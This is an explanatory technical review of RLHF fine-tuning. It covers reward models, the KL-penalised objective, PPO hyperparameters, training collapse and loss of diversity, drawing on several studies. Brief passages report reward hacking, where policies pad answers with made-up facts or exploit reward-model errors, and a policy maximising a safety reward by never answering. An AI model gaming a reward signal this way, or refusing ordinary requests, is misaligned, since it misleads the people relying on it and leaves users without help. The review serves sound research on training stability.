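# Hyperparameter sensitivity and distributional collapse in RLHF fine-tuning of language models

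## How RLHF works and the two ways it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of adjusting a language model so that people prefer its responses. Human raters compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. It became the usual way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that raters preferred the output of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

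A small change in RLHF's training settings can ruin a run, and even a successful run tends to make the model's responses less varied. Researchers have used "collapse" for both failures and for a few other things, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

### From examples to a reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. *RLHF DECIPHERED* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this in reinforcement learning terms: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that gives each token its probability is the policy. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the policy is also a distribution over complete responses. If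 a prompt asks for a cat's name and the model answers "Luna" 60% of the time, "Felix" 30% and "Biscuit" 10%, those three probabilities are its policy for that prompt.

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Judging a response is much easier than writing a good one, so in the second stage people only compare responses. The SFT model produces several responses to the same prompt, and raters mark which they prefer (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). A reward model then learns to reproduce these choices. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

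Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 point means that the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$.

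The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 points to the reward for every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift doesn't change the best policy either. A reward of 3 for a poem therefore can't be compared with a reward of 3 for a piece of arithmetic.

### The objective and its optimum

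The third stage needs prompts but no more human labels. The language model responds to each prompt, the reward model scores the response, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. Maximizing expected reward alone is a bad goal because it can remove variety from the responses. If the reward model gives "Felix" 2 points, "Luna" 1 and "Biscuit" 0, the policy with the highest expected reward answers "Felix" every time.

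Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They point out that it happens even with a perfect reward model and a perfect search over all possible texts, because the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring response, or shares it among several that tie. Real reward models make the problem worse. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety reward, which a model can maximise by never answering. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that language models trained on reward alone often end up producing nonsense.

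RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference is the cat-naming model above, a policy that always answers "Felix" is at a distance of $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ from it, and one that always answers "Biscuit" is at $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$.

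Unlike KL divergence, entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, measures how spread out a single distribution is, without comparing it to a reference. The 60/30/10 policy has an entropy of about 0.90, an even three-way split would have 1.10, and both one-answer policies have zero. Two policies can therefore be equally monotonous even though one has nearly twice the KL penalty of the other.

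The full objective is expected reward minus the weighted penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The weight $\beta$ (some papers write $\eta$ or $\lambda$) is the KL coefficient. It is a hyperparameter, meaning a number that somebody picks before training starts and that the training itself does not learn. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, is another.

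The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write both terms as one average over the policy's responses and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it, to get

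$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimum is the reference probability times the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled to sum to one. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still builds on this result.

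With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy in the cat-naming example answers "Felix" 56% of the time, "Luna" 41% and "Biscuit" 3%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same rewards and reference model, it answers "Felix" more than 99.9% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, RLHF can fail in two separate ways. The target distribution may be poor, or training may fail to reach it.

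The target is hard to reach because nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which Chaudhari and colleagues cite for the LLaMA models, there are around $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by rearranging the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels out of the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Classic RLHF keeps the reward model and approaches the target by trial and error, because tokens are discrete and the reward model's score cannot be differentiated through the choice of a token.

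### PPO in outline

Classic RLHF does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes four networks that have to work together: the policy, a frozen reference model, the reward model and a value model, or critic. The policy is the model being trained, and it starts as the same SFT model as the reference model. The value model predicts how much reward the policy will collect on average from a given point in the text. Zheng and colleagues start it from a copy of the reward model.

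In each round of PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty at each token, equal to $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-probability for that token and the reference model's.

The next step is to estimate the advantage, which is how much better a token or response did than the policy's average in the same situation. At the start of training, the cat-naming policy earns $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.2$ points on average. A good critic predicts 1.2, so "Felix" has an advantage of +0.8, "Luna" of −0.2 and "Biscuit" of −1.2. "Luna" loses probability even though its reward is positive, because that reward is below the average. In a real run, the reward model gives one score at the end of a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, and the critic is used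 to divide the credit among those tokens. If the critic is inaccurate, updates can push the policy in the wrong direction.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, within limits. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

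where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ a small number. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and treat "Felix" as a single token. Its probability of 30% can rise to 36% with the objective rising alongside; past 36% the objective is flat, and there is nothing more to gain in that round. The critic meanwhile adjusts its predictions to the rewards that actually came in, and the next round starts from the new policy.

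PPO in this form uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves from the previous round's policy, and a KL penalty to limit how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run. Many small, clipped steps can still add up to a large change. Xiong and colleagues argue that when an algorithm measures distance only from the previous round, the accumulated updates let the reward dominate the final policy.

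### Two failures, and four meanings of "collapse"

The first failure is training collapse, in which a run breaks down and does not recover. The second is loss of diversity, in which the finished model gives less varied responses than the model it started from. Casper and colleagues list these as separate problems. On training collapse, they note that deep reinforcement learning is unstable in general, with results that depend heavily on the random starting point and are hard to reproduce. They attribute the loss of diversity partly to the change of objective, from matching a distribution in supervised training to earning high scores in reinforcement learning.

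In Korbak and colleagues' terms, a broken run never reached its target. A narrow model may have reached its target exactly, if $\beta$ was small, or it may have lost its variety during training. We can't tell which happened from the narrowness alone.

Papers use "collapse" in at least four senses. One is a training run that breaks down. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes this happening to a model being trained to reason. The first abnormal readings came at step 361, and reward and accuracy had plunged by step 365, a breakdown that took about five updates. The trigger was a set of long, repetitive responses that the automatic checker had marked as correct. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which is about training reasoning models to be brief, counts a run as collapsed when the average length of reasoning falls below a threshold (500 tokens on one maths benchmark) while accuracy stays at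 least 5% below its peak for 200 steps in a row. By that standard, every setting with a length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at the smallest weight, 0.01. One run without that penalty, from a different initialisation, also collapsed.

Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for a policy stuck in a fixed style that the reward model overrates. Unlike the failure in *Stop Summation*, this one can't be detected from reward and training loss alone. In their runs the loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses better. Meanwhile, responses grew longer, the policy drifted from the reference model, and its text became more predictable to itself.

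The third meaning is the loss of diversity itself, called "mode collapse" or "distribution collapse". Korbak and colleagues define distribution collapse strictly, as all probability landing on the best-scoring responses. Casper and colleagues apply "mode collapse" to any drop in the diversity of samples, a far weaker condition. They also point out that some narrowing is welcome. For example, it is better for an assistant that is 90% sure of a yes to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

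The fourth concerns the reward model and can happen before the policy has trained. If a reward model trains on rankings for long enough, its scores can settle into the same distribution for every prompt. A request for a short story should produce a smooth range of scores, and a sum with one right answer should produce two clusters, but a ranking objective does not account for the type of prompt. This failure is called "reward collapse". *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* uses the same name for its broken runs, and so does *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) for a failure caused by data preparation. Cutting one long interaction into several training samples gave them all the same long opening, and training collapsed quickly until the team kept only one sample per interaction. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) adds another term, for a failure that arises when the policy's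 outputs become the data for the next reward model.

A single run can fit more than one of these meanings. *ECHO* (2026) describes training Llama-2-7B to rank lists of driving decisions directly from the rankings, without reinforcement learning. On 600 unseen lists, the model picked the right top item 99.5% of the time. When asked to generate text, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" almost without end. This run was both broken and a distributional collapse, but neither problem showed up in the measure that the training was improving. Fourteen of the 17 model lineages in the study collapsed under the same training.

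### Three explanations from 2023

Three studies from 2023 trace RLHF's problems to different parts of the process. Zheng and colleagues blame weak constraints on the policy, because PPO over-optimises and falls into fixed patterns unless something such as a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, blame PPO itself, because its clipping biases its estimates and its KL controller, which sets and adjusts the penalty, adds more hyperparameters to tune. Xiong and colleagues blame the preference data, which cover only a small fraction of the possible responses and are collected without deliberately exploring the rest.

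The three are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies hold different things fixed. Zhu and colleagues take the reward function as given and ask how best to optimise it, so their experiments can show that one optimiser is steadier than another but cannot rule out the reward model as a source of failure. Xiong and colleagues assume an ideal optimiser that returns $\pi^*$ exactly for any reward function, without tuning. They argue that over-optimisation remains, because the learned reward is reliable only near the responses that people compared. If they are right, a better algorithm than PPO would prevent the broken runs, but it would also more dependably produce a policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

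## The settings of PPO and what each does to a run

Zheng and colleagues came to blame weak constraints on the policy after changing PPO's settings one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter model. They published in July 2023, when PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF, but developers of open models soon turned to other methods. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) observed in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that nearly all the latest open models on public leaderboards used either DPO or rejection sampling, in which a model trains on the best of several of its own responses. Much current training uses GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. These methods still require choosing a learning rate, a batch size and often a KL coefficient, and the PPO experiments remain some of the most detailed evidence on how such choices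 affect training.

### Lessons from simulated robots

Before RLHF became popular, researchers knew that PPO's results depend on implementation details that papers leave out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine such details in the standard PPO code, including dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread and gradually lowering the learning rate. It compares PPO with TRPO, an older algorithm that puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between one policy and the next. On a simulated one-legged robot, PPO scored 2,513 and TRPO scored 2,043. Adding similar implementation details to TRPO raised its score to 2,466, and removing them from PPO lowered its score to 2,142. Most of PPO's lead therefore came from these details and not from clipping, its best-known feature.

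Clipping doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the limit, either. The ratio $\rho$ starts each round at 1 for every token, inside the clipping range, so the first update is the same as it would be without clipping. If the learning rate is too high, that update can carry the policy far past the limit, where the objective is flat and so doesn't pull the policy back. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this is one reason PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate.

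Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested such choices on a much larger scale. They implemented more than 50 in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. Many strongly affected performance, although published descriptions of algorithms usually don't discuss them.

Zheng and colleagues retested the same tricks on language models because it wasn't clear that the results from simulated robots would carry over. A simulated robot collects reward at every step and learns from scratch, whereas a language model usually gets one score at the end of a response and can already write well before PPO begins.

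### Telling a bad run from a good one

The group started from an SFT model it had trained on a million instruction examples. The PPO prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 queries testing whether the model would avoid causing harm. In each round the policy wrote 128 responses, and the algorithm updated the policy and the critic in batches of 32. The learning rates rose gradually over the first 10% of steps, to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic.

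To save time, the group ran most of these tests on a random sample of its Chinese data and stopped each run once the pattern was clear, so the results show how runs behave under different settings but not how good a model each setting could eventually produce.

The runs with plain PPO ended in pattern collapse, and neither the reward curve nor the loss curve could have shown this. The reward curve plots the reward model's scores, so it rises whether the policy is writing better answers or just more of the kind the reward model overrates. The policy's loss depends on advantages, and inflated scores no longer produce large advantages once the critic has learned to predict them.

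Three other measurements did change sharply when the judges and the reward model parted ways. One was perplexity, which for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is 4 if the policy gives each token it writes a probability of one in four, and 1 if it gives each token a probability of one. Falling perplexity means that the policy is settling into a fixed style, made up of phrases to which it assigns high probability.

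The second was response length, and the group could trace the cause to the reward model. The group had paid annotators to compare 39,000 pairs of Chinese responses, mostly to train that model. In the test pairs on which the model and the annotators disagreed most, the response the model scored higher was notably longer and tended to include made-up facts, so a policy can raise its score by padding its answers.

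The third was the KL divergence from the reference model, which shows how far the policy has drifted from the kind of response the reward model can judge reliably.

Length and perplexity are less dependable early warnings. Early in training, both changed in much the same way under every method Zheng and colleagues tried, including the ones that stayed stable. The group suspects that this reflects a bias in the reward model. Somebody watching only the first part of a run could easily mistake a normal change for the start of a collapse.

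The distribution of rewards on a sample of held-out prompts kept roughly the same shape while training was stable, then grew a long tail after the collapse. The group argues that prompts differ in how much reward a response can legitimately earn. If so, the best version of the model is one saved before the tail appears, even though later versions have a higher average reward.

### Rescaling the rewards and advantages

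Reward scaling, one way to steady PPO, divides each reward by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation, $\tilde r = r/\sigma(r)$. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, PPO needed reward scaling to reach its best scores on simulated robots, but Zheng and colleagues found that it didn't change the course of their runs. The lack of effect makes sense if the problem is a reward model that overrates certain responses, because dividing every score by the same number leaves those responses just as far ahead in relative terms.

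Two other groups got different results from dividing by the standard deviation, which they call whitening. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, found that it improved their PPO runs. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They found that whitening made the summaries shorter and that GPT-3.5, the judge, chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, though, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening, so its apparent harm may be only an effect of length.

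Normalising and clipping the reward is more drastic:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\delta$ sets the limit. Suppose the average is 2 points, the standard deviation is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.3. A response that scores 2.2 then counts as +0.2. One that scores 2.5 counts as +0.3, and so does one that scores 7. The policy gains nothing extra from an absurdly high score, but it also can't tell a good response from an excellent one. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of responses would hit one of the two limits.

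Zheng and colleagues' run with $\delta = 0.3$ was steadier than plain PPO, but the warning measurements kept rising slowly, and they concluded that pattern collapse would still occur with longer training. Looser limits let the policy change more and earn higher rewards in the second half of the run, but higher rewards did not mean that people would prefer the responses. Because the reward is not a reliable guide to the best limit, finding it would take many trials. They recommend combining a loose limit with some other constraint.

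PPO can also normalise advantages within each small batch, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then clip them. A strict limit on advantages had much the same effect as clipping rewards but was harder to set. These changes to the advantages also conflicted with clipping the critic's loss, which limits how much the critic learns from one update. Two combinations converged, one using reward scaling with a clipped critic loss and the other normalising and clipping only the rewards and advantages.

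The advantage itself depends on another setting. PPO usually computes it by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which begins with the critic's error at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of the reward from token $t$ onwards, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than the critic's predictions. (This $\delta_t$ is unrelated to the clipping limit.) With $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage depends only on the critic's predictions just before and after it. This estimate varies less but carries over the critic's errors, and it was numerically less stable in Zheng and colleagues' runs. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, the advantage is all the reward that followed minus the critic's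 prediction. This estimate varies more because each token gets credit or blame for everything that came after it.

With the GAE parameter $\lambda$ set to 0.9 and no discount, the error at the end of a 100-token response reaches the first token with a weight of $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. Nearly everything the policy learns about its opening words therefore comes through the critic's predictions, and a bad critic can spoil a run even when the reward model is good.

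### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Zheng and colleagues got longer-lasting stability by limiting the policy directly. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, the warning measurements returned to a stable range late in training instead of diverging. The responses improved a good deal even though the policy's KL divergence from the original stayed close to zero. When the group tried a range of coefficients, each weaker penalty gave a higher reward and let the policy drift further.

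Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and, according to Zheng and colleagues, had not seen the penalty make much difference. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a penalty that small hardly constrains the policy. If a response's log-probability is 20 higher under the policy than under the reference model, the response loses 1 point of reward at $\beta = 0.05$, and a 1-point lead is enough to win 73% of comparisons. At 0.001 it loses only 0.02 points.

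The coefficients are also not directly comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for all their models, but the standard deviation of the reward model's scores was 1.36 for their 2.8-billion-parameter model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Relative to that spread, the same coefficient was about 40% stronger for the smaller model. A $\beta$ copied from another project can therefore constrain the policy quite differently if the reward model's scale is different.

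An entropy bonus is an alternative to the KL penalty that needs no reference model. It rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, which should stop it from becoming too predictable. But training can keep raising the bonus without improving the text. A policy that chose evenly among all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have the highest possible entropy and would write noise. Zheng and colleagues had to clip the bonus to prevent this, and changing the clipping threshold by only 10% made their runs fail. Even with a working threshold, they saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty and recommend the penalty instead.

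The size of the experience buffer, the store of responses that PPO reuses for several updates, mattered less than the researchers expected. These responses go out of date as the policy changes, and the ratio $\rho$ corrects for the difference between the old policy that produced them and the current one. As an extreme test, the researchers fixed the old policy in this ratio at the reference model, which they treat as equivalent to an infinite buffer. The run began to fluctuate only late in training. Adding the KL penalty made it even steadier, but the final policy was worse.

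Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect, and no range gave the lasting stability that the KL penalty did. Limiting the overall size of each gradient also made no visible difference. Zhu and colleagues object to PPO's clipping for other reasons.

### How the networks start

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses. Zheng and colleagues tried starting it from the SFT model instead, with a randomly initialised output layer, and the runs converged to similar results.

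It helped to train the critic alone until its prediction error was close to zero before updating the policy. Otherwise, the first part of a run goes mostly into fixing the critic, while its poor advantage estimates push the policy in no consistent direction. The group recommends this instead of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

The policy's starting point made a much bigger difference. Without supervised fine-tuning first, the policy's language ability deteriorated severely and the run failed. Mukobi and colleagues saw a milder version of this with LLaMA-7B. PPO did not significantly raise the reward when they started from the raw model, but it did when they first trained the model to follow instructions.

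The reward model also needs enough training, and you can't tell from its accuracy when it has had enough. Zheng and colleagues' reward models were about as accurate after 200 steps as after a full pass through the data, but starting PPO from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results.

### PPO-max and its results

Zheng and colleagues combined the choices that worked best into a method they called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards using their past average and variance, applies the KL penalty at each token, and trains the critic before the policy. It also uses a small experience buffer, clips the gradients and the critic's loss, and mixes pre-training text into the updates so that the model forgets less. They ran it for 10,000 steps without a breakdown.

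Annotators compared the English-language model trained with PPO-max to the SFT model it started from. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they preferred the PPO-max response 62% of the time and the SFT response 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On requests for help, the margin was much narrower, at 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar. GPT-4 also compared both models with ChatGPT on the harmlessness prompts, where the SFT model lost 45% of the time and the PPO-max model lost 24%.

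PPO training lowered the model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese test with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions. Mixing in pre-training text reversed part of the drop.

These results show that PPO-max improved on supervised fine-tuning, but not that it produces a better model than carefully tuned ordinary PPO, which the human evaluation left out. The group admits that it focused more on stability than on final performance, and that a stable run is not necessarily a better one. The 10,000-step run, for example, shows that training can continue that long without breaking down, but not that the model is better at step 10,000 than at step 1,000.

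### Does over-optimisation explain the sensitivity?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's sensitivity to over-optimisation. In their account, a setting matters mainly because it determines how soon the policy reaches responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The orderly effect of the KL coefficient fits this account well, as does the finding that clipping rewards delayed the problem but did not remove it.

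Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with one learning rate, without searching for better settings, and repeated everything with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 rated summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

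Both runs used $\beta = 0.05$, the value that had kept Zheng and colleagues' policy close to the reference model. At a divergence of 85, the penalty is 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. PPO optimized the full objective, penalty included, better in these two runs than in the others of their size, even though the summaries were terrible.

The reward models probably explain why only the smallest policies failed. On pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. Over-optimisation was the immediate cause of the failures. The same settings were safe with a better reward model, and no value of $\beta$ is safe for every reward model.

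Mukobi and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of over-optimisation from those of PPO, because their method, SuperHF, does not use PPO. The language model generates 16 responses to each prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest, using supervised learning with a KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, the model earned its highest rewards but gave very similar responses to different prompts. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the responses were almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was only slightly lower. A policy can thus fall into a fixed pattern without PPO, which broadly fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation.

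The same study also contains strong evidence that PPO has problems other than over-optimisation. Across 100 runs from searches over the settings of both methods, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, with the loss growing out of control. Only 15.0% of the PPO runs increased the reward during training, compared with 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. Over-optimisation means raising the reward too far, so it can't explain runs in which the reward never rose.

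The percentages depend on which settings the researchers searched, since a wider search would produce more failures. The researchers were promoting a rival method, SuperHF, but they had spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work, mainly by adjusting the batch size, the KL coefficient and the learning rate. Once they had found good settings, PPO was about as consistent as SuperHF across 20 random seeds, so most of the risk lay in finding those settings. Even then, both of their finished PPO models dropped in GPT-4's ratings, which they suspect was a sign of over-optimisation.

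Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and found that batches of 128 were too small and batches of 2,048 too large for stable training, so they settled on 512. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. They saw this across more than 20 runs.

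Their collapses looked different from Zheng and colleagues'. The model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence, responses became shorter, and the reward dropped sharply. Responses can therefore get longer or shorter when a run fails, and a monitor that checks only for longer ones would miss this kind of failure.

The settings that the four groups ended up with are hard to reconcile into one recipe:

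| Study | Model size | KL coefficient | Batch size | Policy learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | 0.05 | 128 responses, updates of 32 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable with the KL penalty |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B | 0.05 to 0.3 | 512 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | Collapsed below 0.05 |
| Mukobi and colleagues | 7B | 0.2 | 16 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Consistent across seeds after long tuning |
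| Huang and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | 0.05 | 512 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Two 1B runs over-optimised |

The learning rates differ by a factor of ten and the batch sizes by a factor of 32. Part of the explanation is that Mukobi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, which Lin and colleagues also found made PPO more stable. But a batch of 128 was too small for Lin and colleagues and large enough for Zheng and colleagues, who used half the learning rate. The settings have to suit each other, so a value that was safe in one run may not be safe in another.

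Some failures come from implementation details rather than from how hard PPO optimises. Huang and colleagues document more than 20 such details. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on during PPO, the same token gets a different probability each time the network computes it. The ratio $\rho$ then differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

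The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a response, and its outputs elsewhere are almost always negative. In one summary, most positions scored between about −7 and −2, while the end marker scored 0.65. If the policy reaches the length limit before ending its response, the response has no valid reward, so Huang and colleagues assign it a fixed score of −1. Many programs also use the end marker to fill empty space in a batch. Supervised training then ignores the marker along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop.

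The critic is the most likely source of the sudden breakdowns. In Lin and colleagues' runs, its loss jumped just before the policy collapsed or at the same moment. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest the critic is the source. Their runs were steadier when they trained the critic first, and there was some fluctuation at the start with every KL coefficient they tried, before the policy had time to over-optimise anything.

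A stronger KL penalty may help with both problems, since a policy that changes slowly is easier for the critic to track. If the penalty helps, that is therefore only weak evidence that over-optimisation was the cause. Repairing the critic directly has proved harder. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for it without much benefit. They then restored the model from three rounds before a collapse, reset the critic and trained it alone for one round. The restarted runs reached a much higher reward but still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 rounds.

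## Clipping, the KL controller and a squared-error alternative

In June 2023, a month before Zheng and colleagues published, Zhu and colleagues proposed a different fix, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA). It keeps the critic but replaces PPO's rule for updating the policy. APA uses no clipping or probability ratios, and the weight of its KL penalty stays fixed throughout a run.

### The case against PPO's update

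PPO evaluates a new policy on the old policy's responses, using the ratio $\rho$ to correct for the difference between the two policies. Suppose an update changes the cat-naming policy's probabilities for "Luna", "Felix" and "Biscuit" from 60/30/10 to 45/50/5 percent. Using the old policy's advantages, the new policy's average advantage is $0.45 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times (-1.2) = 0.25$. Weighting the old policy's responses by $\rho$ also gives 0.25 on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

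With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping lowers the ratio for "Felix" from 1.67 to 1.2 and raises the ratios for "Luna" and "Biscuit" from 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.8. The estimate drops to about 0.10. This bias is deliberate, but its size depends on $\epsilon$ and on how far the policy moves in a round, which in turn depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

Zhu and colleagues also object to the adaptive KL controller, which adjusts $\beta$ during training. It comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to GPT-2. Their runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let $\beta$ change to reach it:

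$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

If the divergence is twice the target, $\beta$ rises by 2% per step, so it takes 35 steps to double. The controller requires a starting $\beta$, a target and a speed of adjustment, while a fixed penalty requires only one number.

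Changing $\beta$ changes both the optimal policy and what the critic has to predict, because the critic learns from rewards that include the KL penalty.

### Deriving APA

APA applies the KL-penalised objective to one token at a time. Given the text so far, $s$, the best policy for the next token $a$ has a high expected advantage and a small KL divergence from the reference model. The derivation of the optimum for whole responses carries over, with the advantage in place of the reward:

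$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the advantage under the previous round's policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. (Zhu and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$.) APA moves the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, towards this target by minimising the squared difference between $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$.

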